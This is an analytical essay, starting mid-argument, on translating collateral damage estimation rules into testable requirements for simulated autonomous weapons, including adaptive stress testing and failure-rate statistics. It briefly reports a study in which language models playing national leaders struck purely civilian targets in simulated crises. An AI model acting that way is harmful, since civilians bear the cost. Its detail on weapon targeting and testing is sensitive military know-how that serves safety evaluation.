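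The second check needs the harmful distance on its own, which the radius tables may not list. To recover it, a tester would have to subtract the error included in the table, which for a precision weapon may be larger than the weapon's own error. If a listed radius of 40 metres includes a 10-metre error, the harmful distance is 30 metres, but a tester who subtracted the weapon's own 3-metre error would get 37. Only the munitions group that produces the tables could supply the right figure.

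### Metres, people and yes-or-no facts

The core requirement joins its alternatives with "or", so its margin is the largest of their margins. But one of those margins is measured in metres, another is a number of people, and the approval is either yes or no. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* warns that a margin that mixes physical units this way has no direct physical meaning.

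In the night attack, the house is 25 metres from the aimpoint, the casualty cut-off is 2 and there is no approval from above. The distance margin is 25 − 40 = −15 metres and the casualty margin is −1 person. If the tester codes a missing approval as −1, the largest of the three margins is −1. If the simulator stores distances in kilometres, the distance margin becomes −0.015, which is now the largest, so the run seems to have only just missed compliance. The scene is unchanged, and so is the pass-or-fail verdict, since all three margins are negative, but a search that follows the margin may head in a different direction. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* calls this the scale problem and describes it as widely recognised in the field.

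The usual remedy is to scale each margin before comparing them, but a poorly chosen scale can also mislead. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the example of a requirement that covers both a vehicle's speed and its engine revolutions. One run had a speed margin of 45. Dividing that by 2,100, a figure that suits engine revolutions, gives about 0.02, which suggests that the run almost failed, although the speed was far from its limit. The paper instead scales each margin by the range of the condition that produced it.

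For CDE, a tester could divide the distance margin by the radius and the casualty margin by the cut-off. The night attack then scores −15/40 = −0.375 for distance and −1/2 = −0.5 for casualties. The distance score is the larger of the two, and it means the house is too close by 37.5 percent of the radius. This scaling doesn't work if the casualty cut-off is zero. The tester could instead divide by a fixed number of casualties, but if that number were 30, one casualty too many would score only −0.03 and look like a near miss. Choosing the scale therefore means deciding how bad one extra casualty is compared with a few metres of distance, and testers should state that choice openly.

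Some testers avoid a common scale by ranking the rules. *ScenicRules* gives each driving rule a weight that is a power of two and adds the weights of the rules a run violates. A run that breaks the rule against collisions (weight 8) and the rule on clearance to the right (weight 1) scores 9. In a weapons test, a missing identification could have the highest weight, followed by a missing approval and then a breach of a fuze restriction. The score would show which kind of rule the weapon broke, but not by how much.

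*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) instead proposes weighing aims against each other when testing autonomous weapons in simulation. In its hypothetical case, the weapon's decision depends on force protection and proportionality, and the method derives their weights automatically. Weighted scores fit CDE poorly, however, because a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another, while under CDE, distance from civilians can't make up for failing to identify the target.

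### Which rules translate

The rules fall into three groups, according to what a tester needs in addition to the simulator.

| Group | Rule | What the tester must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Translates cleanly | Identification and approval come before the attack | Nothing beyond the log of the run |
| | Restrictions on weapon, fuze and time of day | Nothing beyond the log of the run |
| | No cluster weapons at Level 4 | Nothing beyond the log of the run |
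| Needs outside data | Distance at least equal to the radius | The classified radius tables |
| | Casualty estimate | Population densities for the region |
| | Estimate within the cut-off | A limit, since doctrine dropped the cut-off in 2018 |
| | Casualties from a toxic plume or flood | A model from a specialist agency |
| Stays a judgment | Positive identification | What counts as "reasonable certainty" |
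| | Dual-use target | The main function of the building |
| | Human shields | Whether people are there by choice |
| | Excessive harm | The value of the military advantage |

An outsider without the secret data can still compare two weapons using invented values, or use the casualty number as a score without a pass mark. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) used such a score for three language models, all since superseded, that played national leaderships in 90 simulated crises. Each strike on a civilian or dual-use target had a preset number of expected civilian deaths. LLaMA-3.1's strikes averaged 28.4 expected deaths, and Gemini-2.5's averaged 17.6. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 early in the crises to 27.7 late in them.

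Drinkall took the idea from the American cut-off value, and cites a report that it was 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. But the score leaves out injuries, which the CDE worksheet includes, and an average below the cut-off can include single strikes far above it. The scores can therefore rank the models but cannot show whether any of them would have stayed within American rules. The study treats attacks on purely civilian targets separately, under a rule that no model should break. All three models broke it, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. A simulator can check that rule without secret data if whoever wrote the scenario has labelled each target.

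Labelling is also the practical answer for dual-use buildings, but it skips a decision that commanders have to make. Under the 2015 rules, they determine a building's predominant function from current intelligence and then decide whether it has lost its protection. The law has no intermediate category. Drinkall quotes the Pentagon's law of war manual, according to which such objects "are either military objectives or they are not". If a scenario labels a television station as dual-use, the test can show whether the weapon treated it accordingly, but not whether the label was right.

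The rule against excessive harm is the hardest to translate. The nearest published attempt is *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023). It draws on the law and NATO's targeting procedure, but does not translate CDE or use temporal logic. Its model gives each possible attack one number for military advantage and another for civilian well-being. A proportionality test rejects attacks whose expected harm is too great for the advantage, and a coefficient sets the threshold. An earlier conference paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), experimentally tests a formal model for the same purpose.

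According to Zurek and colleagues, the main difficulty is finding the numbers, not comparing them. Every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten. But they might disagree about whether it is worse to destroy a museum full of art or a hotel with civilians inside, and two reasonable commanders could reach opposite decisions about attacking an enemy headquarters meeting in either building. The law allows both decisions if neither is unreasonable. A failure condition has to give one answer, so a tester could use it only for extreme cases where nearly all commanders would agree.

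Zurek and colleagues also include a test that CDE lacks, which selects the available attacks with the best balance of advantage and harm. A tester cannot tell from a single run whether a weapon passed this test, because the run contains only the attack the weapon chose. The tester would also have to simulate the alternatives. CDE is easier to check in this respect, since an analyst may stop at the first low call.

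### Where competent analysts differ

Even the clean rules leave room for disagreement, because the procedure sometimes permits more than one method. For example, the three ways to choose a building at Level 4 give different margins in the earlier example of the concrete block (50 metres away, radius 40 metres) and the mud-brick house (70 metres away, radius 75 metres).

| Method | Calculation | Margin | Call |
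|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest building | 50 − 40 | +10 m | Low |
| Each building separately | Smaller of 50 − 40 and 70 − 75 | −5 m | High |
| Weakest building's radius for all | 50 − 75 | −25 m | High |

The choice also affects the casualty estimate. The third method places both buildings inside the hazard area, so the estimate also includes people in the concrete block. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that using a weaker building type can raise the estimate, and call this the more conservative approach.

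Analysts who override the population table may also disagree about the pattern of life, meaning people's daily movements around the target. Suppose a drone spends one evening filming the house 25 metres from the weapons store, and nobody appears in the footage. One analyst concludes the house is empty and estimates no casualties. Another thinks the family may have stayed indoors, and keeps the table's estimate of 3. With a cut-off of 2, the first analyst makes a low call and the second a high one. The 2015 rules for the casualty estimate set no minimum period of observation and let commands use "their discretion, experience, and current intelligence".

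Shielding raises a similar problem. Analysts may use accredited software to decide whether something shields a building, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff also allow them to judge by eye. The rules for tents are firmer. Tents count as outdoor places, and if nobody has studied the pattern of life, the analyst uses the density for poor rural houses.

A tester could handle such differences by evaluating each run under every method the procedure permits. If the run fails under all of them, the weapon has clearly broken the rules. If it fails under only some, as with the two buildings, the tester should report the result as disputed. This would keep the weapon's developer from choosing the most lenient method after seeing the result. It would also show how many apparent failures depend on the analyst's choice of method.

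### Breaking the procedure and causing harm

The core requirement concerns what the weapon or its operators knew. A simulator also contains the true state of the scene, including civilians nobody detected, so the tester can add a second requirement about what the strike actually did. *FixDrive* makes a similar distinction for cars, where safety means both obeying traffic rules and avoiding collisions. A driver can run a red light at an empty crossing without hurting anyone, or obey every rule and still hit a child who runs into the road.

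For a weapon, serious harm could mean that the strike kills or seriously wounds more civilians than estimated. For a low call at Levels 1 to 4, where the estimate is zero casualties, a single serious wound would count as serious harm. The two requirements then give four possible results.

| | No serious simulated harm | Serious simulated harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedure obeyed** | Pass | Counts against the standard, and possibly the weapon |
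| **Procedure broken** | Procedural failure: the weapon was lucky | Procedural failure that also caused harm |

A procedural failure matters even when it harms no civilians. A weapon that fires at a truck it has not identified may happen to hit soldiers, but the same behaviour would kill a family in another run. A test that counted only civilian casualties would miss this weakness unless one of its runs put a family in the truck.

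If a weapon obeys the procedure and civilians are still seriously harmed, the fault may lie in the rules. In the earlier low-risk strike, 20 people are just outside the hazard area, each with a 9 percent chance of a serious wound. If the wounds are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85 percent. Most simulated runs of this scenario would therefore include serious harm because of the per-person limit, however well the weapon performed.

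The bombing of the car-bomb factory in Hawija belongs in the same cell of the table, because the planners' model left out secondary explosions. If a simulated weapon repeated that attack with the same information, it would pass the core requirement.

To find out whether the weapon was partly at fault, the tester can evaluate the distance condition twice, once with the objects the weapon detected and once with all the objects in the scene. Suppose the weapon detected only the house 60 metres from the weapons store, but a displaced family is sheltering in a shed 30 metres from the store. If the 40-metre radius also applies to the shed, the margin is +20 metres for the detected objects and −10 metres for all the objects. If the family was visible to the weapon's sensors, the developer needs to correct a detection fault. If no sensor could have detected them, better software would not have protected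 them, and whoever maintains the standard has to decide whether to add an allowance for people who cannot be detected.

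## How would a test search for violations?

After defining what counts as a failure, testers still have to find runs in which the weapon fails, and a good weapon will rarely fail. One way to find them is adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program controls the simulated surroundings and searches for the most probable way to make the system fail. This finds rare failures much faster than random trials do, but it depends on knowing how likely each disturbance is, and testers cannot infer a failure rate from its results.

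### Adaptive stress testing step by step

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the method and apply it to a prototype of ACAS X, software that alerts pilots to nearby aircraft and instructs them to climb or descend. The tester needs a simulator that contains the system, a set of disturbances that the search may control, a model of how probable each disturbance is, and a reward, which is the score the search tries to maximise. A search then works as follows:

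1. The simulator starts from a fixed scene.
2. The search program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step.
3. The system reacts, and the simulator moves forward one time step.
4. The simulator reports how likely that disturbance was and whether the system has failed.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the system fails or time runs out.
6. The program adds up its rewards and uses the total to choose disturbances in the next run.

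The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one,} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, often zero, and $d$, the miss distance, is how far the run was from a failure. The last line is the logarithm of the probability of disturbance $x$ when the simulation is in state $s$. Rarer disturbances have lower logarithms, so they give the search a lower total. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest total is the most probable one.

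The penalty for missing must be large enough that the search scores better by finding a failure. A failure that needs a one-in-1,000 disturbance lowers the score by about 6.9 points, since the natural logarithm of 0.001 is −6.9. An uneventful run that ends 20 metres short of a failure loses 20 points if the simulator measures in metres, but only 0.02 if it measures in kilometres. With kilometres, the search would score best by leaving the scene undisturbed. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that a search rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those and never find a failure.

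The method does not require access to the system's code. Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program and controlled only the random seeds, the numbers that determine what the simulator's random processes produce. A weapons developer could keep its software private in the same way. The secret radius tables would be harder to protect, because an outsider who knew the distance to a house and received the margin could subtract the margin from the distance to get the radius.

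### Random sampling and margin-only search

Random sampling is simpler. The tester draws disturbances at their natural frequency and waits for a failure. If one run in 1,000 fails, 300 random runs have a 26 percent chance of including a failure. Lee and colleagues gave random sampling and adaptive search the same computing time on 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random sampling found none, while the adaptive search found more as its computing time increased.

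In a longer search of 100 encounters, 18 ended in a near-collision. Another search, with three aircraft, found 25 near-collisions in 100 encounters. In one of these, all three aircraft received the same instruction and approached one another without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this rare fault and were working on it, which is some evidence that the search finds real problems.

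The other alternative is falsification that only minimises the margin. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes this as the common approach. In its example, a car's automatic transmission, the search varies the throttle and brake until the car violates a formula. This works well when every permitted input is a fair test, as any combination of throttle and brake within the limits may be. It works less well when the inputs include people's behaviour, because a search that ignores probability can make them do anything, however unlikely.

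### Two runs at the weapons store

A tester could let the search control four kinds of disturbance in the weapons store example. Each needs a probability from somewhere.

| Disturbance | Example | Possible source for its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Location error | The store's recorded coordinates are 8 metres off | The military's figures for target location error |
| Sensor noise | Haze blurs the camera image | Trials of the sensor |
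| Outdated map data | The map shows a shed that no longer exists | Comparisons of old and new images |
| People moving | A resident walks into a field | Long-term surveillance, if it exists |

Without disturbances, the distance margin for the house is 60 − 40 = +20 metres. In this example, the casualty cut-off is zero, the population table counts the house as occupied, and no senior commander has approved a high call, so a strike with a negative margin violates the core requirement.

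In the first run, a blurred image and an outdated map lead the weapon to choose an aimpoint 25 metres closer to the house. The distance falls to 35 metres and the margin to 35 − 40 = −5 metres. The radius includes an allowance for error, but not for choosing a different aimpoint.

If a bomb missed its aimpoint by 25 metres, the procedural margin would still be +20 metres, because testers measure it from the aimpoint.

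In the second run, the aimpoint is correct, but a resident walks into a field 88 metres away. The resident is in view of the weapon's camera before release, but the weapon attacks anyway. The 90-metre radius for people outdoors now applies, so the margin is 88 − 90 = −2 metres.

If the resident had instead walked out while the bomb was falling, the weapon would not have broken the procedure, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not expect analysts to predict individual passers-by. The tester should still record any injury under the separate requirement about outcomes.

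Suppose, for illustration, that the aimpoint error has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the resident's walk has a probability of 1 in 50. A search that compared only the margins would rank the aimpoint error as worse, because its margin is −5 metres and the walk's is −2 metres. Adaptive stress testing would report the resident's walk first, because it is 20 times as likely. The developer should fix both faults, but the one involving the resident would endanger people more often.

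The standard reward doesn't measure how severe a failure is. Once the search finds a failure, it only looks for more likely ones, so a run that endangers one farmer counts the same as a run that endangers a full apartment block. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) uses a reward that includes both severity and likelihood. A weapons tester could do the same, using the casualty estimate to measure severity.

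### Trivial failures

If the failure condition is harm to a civilian, a search without a probability model can always find a violation, for example by making a pedestrian appear beside the store a second before the explosion. No weapon could avoid that harm, so the engineers would learn nothing about their own weapon.

The problem also arises with a probability model. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search tended to report unavoidable accidents, such as pedestrians walking into a stopped car. They changed the failure condition so that a collision counted only if the car had behaved improperly beforehand, according to a formal set of driving rules. Before the change, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. Afterwards, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter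 of the time steps in most of the collisions. In one of them, sensor noise kept the car from braking at all for a pedestrian who stepped out in front of it.

CDE could serve the same purpose as those driving rules. The core requirement depends on the information the weapon or its operators had at release, so a pedestrian who appears too late does not count against the weapon. This separation of a weapon's mistakes from bad luck is one of the best reasons to use CDE in a test.

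### Where would the probabilities come from?

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) state in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene. The ACAS X team had such a model for two-aircraft encounters, which researchers had built from extensive radar data covering all of American airspace. There is no known public equivalent for civilians in a war zone, and the military's population tables do not cover how often someone walks into a field.

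The missing data could change which failure the search reports first, even if the weapon and the scene stay the same. If the resident's walk has a probability of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 50, the aimpoint error becomes the more likely failure by a factor of five. A tester without good data should therefore repeat the search with several models of civilian movement and report which failures appear under all of them.

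Even good data can mislead if people behave differently in the situation under test. In some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards the other aircraft. The researchers judged these manoeuvres to be even rarer than their model predicted, partly because the simulator left out the early alerts that make real pilots more careful. Civilians also react to danger, and a model based on peacetime movements would miss families crowding into one house for safety.

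A tester who doesn't know how probable different behaviours are can still penalise implausible ones. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, which tested software that steers ships away from collisions. Their search controlled several other ships, and the reward discouraged abrupt changes of course. Similar limits on simulated civilians could rule out running at impossible speeds or walking through walls. Such limits remove absurd failures, but they do not show which of the remaining failures are likely.

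Another partial remedy is to compare two systems under the same assumptions. Lee and colleagues searched for encounters in which ACAS X had a near-collision but TCAS, the older system it was to replace, did not, and then for the reverse. Each search covered 2,700 encounters and returned 27,000 runs. The first found 28 near-collisions and the second 39, which agreed with other evidence that the new system was safer. A tester could compare two versions of a weapon's software the same way. An error in the civilian model would affect both versions, though not necessarily to the same degree.

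### Why one injury does not prove a violation

A single injured figure does not show that the weapon broke the rules, because a low call at Levels 1 to 3 allows up to a 10 percent risk of a serious wound at the edge of the hazard area. Over ten repeats at that risk, the chance of at least one serious wound is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

An outcome test has to run many repeats and compare the share that cause a serious wound with the limit. If the true risk were exactly at the 10 percent limit, 300 repeats would produce an average of 30 serious wounds. A total of 33 could easily be chance, but 40 or more would occur less than 5 percent of the time, so it would be reasonable evidence that the true risk is above the limit.

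This means an adaptive search for bad outcomes takes a lot of computation. Each scene it chooses has to be run many times, with different aiming errors and fragment patterns, before the tester can tell whether the scene counts as a failure. Running each of 2,000 scenes 300 times would take 600,000 simulated strikes. A tester who has the weapon's damage data could reduce the computation by calculating the probability of a wound directly. The procedural requirement avoids this problem, because a tester can judge from one run whether the weapon attacked with a negative margin and no approval.

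### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a tester draws 300 scenes independently and at random, and the weapon violates the core requirement in none of them. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. For a failure rate of 1 percent, that probability is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

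For any large number of runs $n$ without a failure, the bound is approximately $3/n$. Three thousand such runs give a bound of 0.1 percent. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a bound of one in a billion would take about three billion runs. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. Even 1 percent may be too high for a weapon that a military uses often. At that rate, there would be 140 violations in 14,000 strikes, which is roughly the number in the American-led coalition's data for Iraq.

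Runs chosen by an adaptive search do not support this bound. The search picks each run based on earlier ones, so the runs are not independent, and it favours disturbances that are rare in reality. Three hundred runs without a violation might all be slight variations on one scene.

A tester also cannot treat the share of searches that find a failure as a failure rate. The search found a near-collision in 18 percent of the two-aircraft encounters it examined. In the two largest sets of simulated encounters that Lee and colleagues cite, which total about 81 million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had near-collisions in two to four of every 10,000.

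The failure rate can also be higher than the probability of the most likely failure. Koren and colleagues point out that every other failure must be at most as likely, but there may be many of them. Fifty separate failures with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each could add up to a rate of almost 5 percent.

To estimate a rate without running billions of simulations, testers can use importance sampling. They deliberately make dangerous disturbances more common, then give each result a weight that corrects for this. In the notation of Corso and colleagues' survey, slightly simplified, the estimate is

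$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, f_i,$$

where $p$ is the real probability of the disturbances in run $i$, $q$ is the probability the tester used, and $f_i$ is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it did not.

Suppose a resident is in the field in 2 percent of real cases, but the tester puts one there in 150 of 300 runs. The weapon wrongly attacks in 60 of those 150 runs and never fails in the others, so the raw failure rate is 20 percent. To correct for the oversampling, the tester weights each failure by the real share of cases with a resident divided by the share in the test, which is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. The corrected estimate is 60 × 0.04/300 = 0.8 percent. This estimate depends on the 2 percent figure, and would fall to 0.08 percent if the true figure were 0.2 percent. The sampling plan must also give every disturbance that could cause a failure some chance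 of occurring.

A sensible test would therefore use adaptive stress testing first, then estimate the rate with new runs. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* similarly recommends finding the region where failures are likely, testing it further, and then certifying a failure probability.

Testers also need to decide in advance when to stop, because if they keep checking the results and stop as soon as the bound looks good enough, the stated confidence will be too high. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) provides a bound that remains valid whenever testers stop, even if earlier results influence the choice of tests. But testers must know how the distribution of tests differs from that of real use, so this method also needs data on civilian movement.

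### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists, because a search with different disturbances or more computing time might find one. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the 82 encounters in which they found no near-collision were safe or whether the search had missed something. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* lists, among the questions that need more research, how sure testers can be of a system's safety after finding no failure.

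The search may have become stuck. According to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most extreme or most likely one, and miss the others. Newer methods reward finding a variety of failures, and *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) reports up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods on driving and robotics tasks. A tester can also plant a known fault in a copy of the weapon's software and check that the search finds it. If it does, finding no violations in the real software is more convincing.

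Testers cannot assume that a system that succeeds in a hard scene will also succeed in an easier one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that eight automated driving systems were too inconsistent to justify that assumption. A weapon that correctly holds fire when a house is 35 metres from the target might attack when the house is 30 metres away, perhaps because its software classifies the closer building as part of the target. Testers therefore need to sample ordinary scenes as well as extreme ones.

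The simulator may also differ from the real world. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation* notes that failures found in simulation often do not occur in the real system, and that real failures can be missing from the simulation. If a simulator left out secondary explosions, as the planners' model did at Hawija, a search could not find one, however long it ran.

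## Which assumptions fail when the weapon selects the target?

CDE assumes that people have examined a particular target at a known place before the attack. When a weapon selects its own target, the people who launch it do not know which object it will attack, or exactly where and when. Testers can restate some of the rules to allow for this, but other rules require human judgment at a point when no one will be observing the target.

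A loitering weapon shows the difficulty. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. An interview in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes one that flies to an area, turns on its sensor and checks images until its software recognises a Russian tank. Suppose the operators give such a weapon a search area 10 kilometres square, a target type (tanks) and two hours. They have no particular tank in mind, and they lose contact with the weapon after launch. As in the weapons store example, the invented radii are 400 metres at Level 1 and 200 metres for a surface burst at Level 3.

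### Someone has already identified the target

Collateral damage estimation (CDE) stops if nobody has positively identified the target. This works for a human team because intelligence staff or the crew identify the target before the analyst starts. Read literally, the rule forbids any estimate for a loitering weapon before launch, because the weapon has not yet selected a target.

The rule does not require a person to make the identification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list electronic sensors, friend-or-foe systems and "other physics-based identification techniques" alongside visual recognition, and leave the detailed requirements to each combatant command. A weapon could use such techniques on board to make the final identification just before the attack.

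The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the right one. With Israel's Harpy, people do the third task before launch by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets. The weapon does much of the rest by comparing each radar signal with a stored library and breaking off its attack if the signal stops. Misidentification is unlikely because the signal that guides the weapon also identifies the object as a hostile radar.

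A weapon that relies on a camera has a harder task. Sari's example is modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can learn what a type of target looks like. Its software matches visual features, which are only a proxy for military status, so it could mistake a lorry for a rocket launcher.

A tester can repair the identification condition by splitting it into two requirements. People must have approved the target type for the area before launch, and the object must belong to that type. The tester has to take the object's true type from the simulator, because a weapon that mistakes a bus for a tank will report a tank. Even a careful human team makes some mistakes, so the tester should measure "reasonable certainty" over many runs, as the share of attacked objects that were tanks.

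The share of matches that are correct depends heavily on the search area. Suppose the software recognises 99 percent of tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. In an area with 50 tanks and 50 civilian vehicles, it would flag about 49.5 tanks and 0.05 civilian vehicles, so almost every match would be correct. In an area with 5 tanks and 5,000 civilian vehicles, it would flag about 5 of each, so half the matches would be wrong. Whoever draws the search area therefore helps determine how reliable the identification is, and a good result in one area is weak evidence of reliability in another with more civilian traffic.

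The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting others to objects that are military by nature. Tanks and warships are military by nature, whereas a bridge becomes a military target only through its use or location. The restriction would remove most questions about dual use, but it would not address harm to the target's surroundings, since a correctly identified tank may be parked beside a house.

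### The surroundings are known

At Level 1 the analyst checks images for collateral objects around the target, and warns the commander if the newest image is at least 90 days old. This is manageable for one target, because a circle with a radius of 400 metres covers about half a square kilometre. The loitering weapon's search area is 100 square kilometres, about 200 times as large.

The weapon's camera images are much newer than a 90-day-old photograph. But an image of a warehouse may not show that families have moved into it, and a camera set to detect tanks may not record the building at all. Old maps can also show buildings in the wrong place. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that several lower-grade image and terrain sources are too inaccurate for automated estimation tools to show positions reliably.

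When planners do not yet know where their weapons will land, the procedure already lets the analyst measure the radius outwards from the outline of the whole target area. One possible repair is for a tester to treat the search area as the target and require that no collateral objects lie inside it or within 400 metres of its edge.

This repair works at sea or in empty desert, which is roughly where militaries have used autonomous weapons so far. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that these weapons attack objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often under human supervision. It also warns that militaries are loosening these limits. In inhabited country the repair is too strict to be useful, because a single farmhouse would make all 100 square kilometres high risk.

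A weapon with an assigned target can have the same problem. According to Sari, the maker of the SPICE-250 leaves it to the user's policy whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target. The maker has said that automatic selection of a second target could be added in the future. An estimate for the first target does not cover the surroundings of the second. The simple fix is to let the weapon switch only to a target that has its own estimate.

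### Nobody could have predicted the passers-by

CDE leaves out passers-by whose presence analysts cannot predict. A human team can tolerate this omission because it knows the place and roughly the time of the attack. It can find out when a market opens or a school closes, and somebody is often watching the site just before the strike.

The people who launch the loitering weapon don't know where or when it will strike, so they can predict almost nothing about who will be outdoors near the target. Nearly every pedestrian and driver in the search area therefore counts as an unpredictable passer-by. If the tester kept the exception as written, it would excuse most attacks that endangered people in the open.

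The tester can instead count a person as a collateral object if the weapon's sensors could have detected them before the last moment it could break off the attack. That moment may come at or soon after release for an ordinary bomb, but seconds before impact for a loitering weapon that can pull out of its dive. The revised rule is therefore stricter for the loitering weapon, which is fair because it has longer to detect people and break off.

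### The estimate is still current

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call collateral damage estimates "perishable". An estimate based on surveillance is valid only while someone keeps that information current. A targeting team can keep watching until the attack, but nobody can send new information to a loitering weapon once it is out of contact.

A tester can give each estimate an expiry time and require

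$$E \rightarrow t - t_{\text{update}} \le T_{\max},$$

where $t$ is the time of the attack, $t_{\text{update}}$ is when the weapon last received current information, and $T_{\max}$ is the longest permitted gap. The 2015 text does not give a value for $T_{\max}$. The 90-day rule for images is no substitute, as it only triggers a warning.

An on-board clock can enforce limits based on predictable changes. With a cut-off value of 2, the weapons store in the earlier example had a low call only by day. If a loitering weapon reached that area one hour before dark and searched for two hours, the clock would restrict attacks on the store to the first hour. It would not help if displaced families arrived in the afternoon. A shorter expiry time makes such surprises less likely, but it also shortens the search.

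### The weapon works as designed

CDE assumes that the weapon, including its guidance system, works as designed. This assumption is workable when people choose the aimpoint, because a guidance fault then affects only the weapon's path to a place they have already checked. Engineers can also measure how often a type of bomb fails.

In an autonomous weapon, the software that guides the weapon may also choose its target. A test that assumes this software works cannot detect the faults it is meant to find. "As designed" is also ambiguous for software that learns from examples. If engineers accept a classifier that is wrong once in 1,000 images, it can mistake a bus for a tank and still meet its specification.

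The tester should therefore keep the assumption for the motor, fuze and warhead, but drop it for the parts that detect, identify or choose targets. The tester can include hardware failures, at their measured rates, in a separate set of runs. Software errors also need repeated tests with many copies of the weapon. A force cannot assume that errors are independent across identical weapons, because 20 of them may all make the same mistake about a bus that two human teams might judge differently.

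### Nothing else explodes

CDE also leaves out secondary explosions because, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nobody can consistently measure or predict them. The commander is expected to consider the extra risk. That safeguard failed at Hawija, even though the planners knew they were attacking a bomb factory.

The commander who launches a loitering weapon cannot even consider the individual target. One tank may be full of ammunition and another empty, and a camera cannot tell them apart. Giving each target type a longer radius, based on the largest load it normally carries, would partly fix this. If the load could hurt people 300 metres away, the 200-metre radius becomes at least 300 metres. This requires data on exploding vehicles that are not in the public tables, and the longer radius would still not account for explosives hidden in a nearby house. The tester can put such explosives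 in some scenes and record the harm under the separate requirement about outcomes.

### One target at a time

The casualty worksheet estimates casualties for one target at a time and does not total them across targets. In a campaign run by people, commanders can track the total and change the rules, and the time analysts need for each estimate slows attacks.

A large group of autonomous weapons could attack much faster. If 50 weapons each attack a target with an estimate of 2 casualties, and the cut-off for a low rating is 2, every strike is rated low although the expected total is 100 casualties. Risk to a single person can also add up across strikes. Two strikes on neighbouring targets might each give a bystander a 9 percent risk of a serious wound, under the 10 percent limit. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.91², or about 17 percent.

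A simulator can easily check a limit on the total. For strikes $k = 1, \dots, n$ in one mission, the condition would be

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} C_k \le B,$$

where $C_k$ is the casualty estimate for each strike and $B$ is the most the mission may cause. A similar rule could limit the combined risk to each person. The public text gives no value for $B$, so a commander would have to set it before launch. If the weapons cannot communicate, the commander must also divide it among them in advance. Otherwise each weapon might use the whole allowance.

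### A commander weighs everything else

The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the factors that may outweigh an estimate include the aims of the operation, the rules of engagement, the character of the target, and the risks to friendly forces and wider strategy. A commander can therefore refuse a strike with a low estimate because the target is unimportant, or approve one with a high estimate because the target is very important.

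Commanders can make some of these judgments before launching the loitering weapon, but they cannot judge whether a particular strike would be excessive. Sari argues that nobody can assess proportionality until there is a specific target, because both the expected harm and the military advantage depend on it. This leaves three options. People can make the assessment after the weapon has found a target, which requires a communication link and slows the attack. The weapon can make it, although nearly everyone agrees that current software cannot do this. Or the weapon can break off the attack whenever it finds a collateral concern.

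Only the third option gives a tester a simple condition for a weapon without a link:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl[\,E \rightarrow P \wedge \min_i (d_i - R_i) \ge 0 \wedge \neg D\,\bigr].$$

The weapon may attack only an identified target that has no collateral object within the radius and is neither dual-use nor hazardous in itself. This is the core requirement without the alternatives that allow an attack based on an acceptable casualty estimate, senior approval or self-defence. Field estimates are a partial precedent because they normally stop before Level 4.

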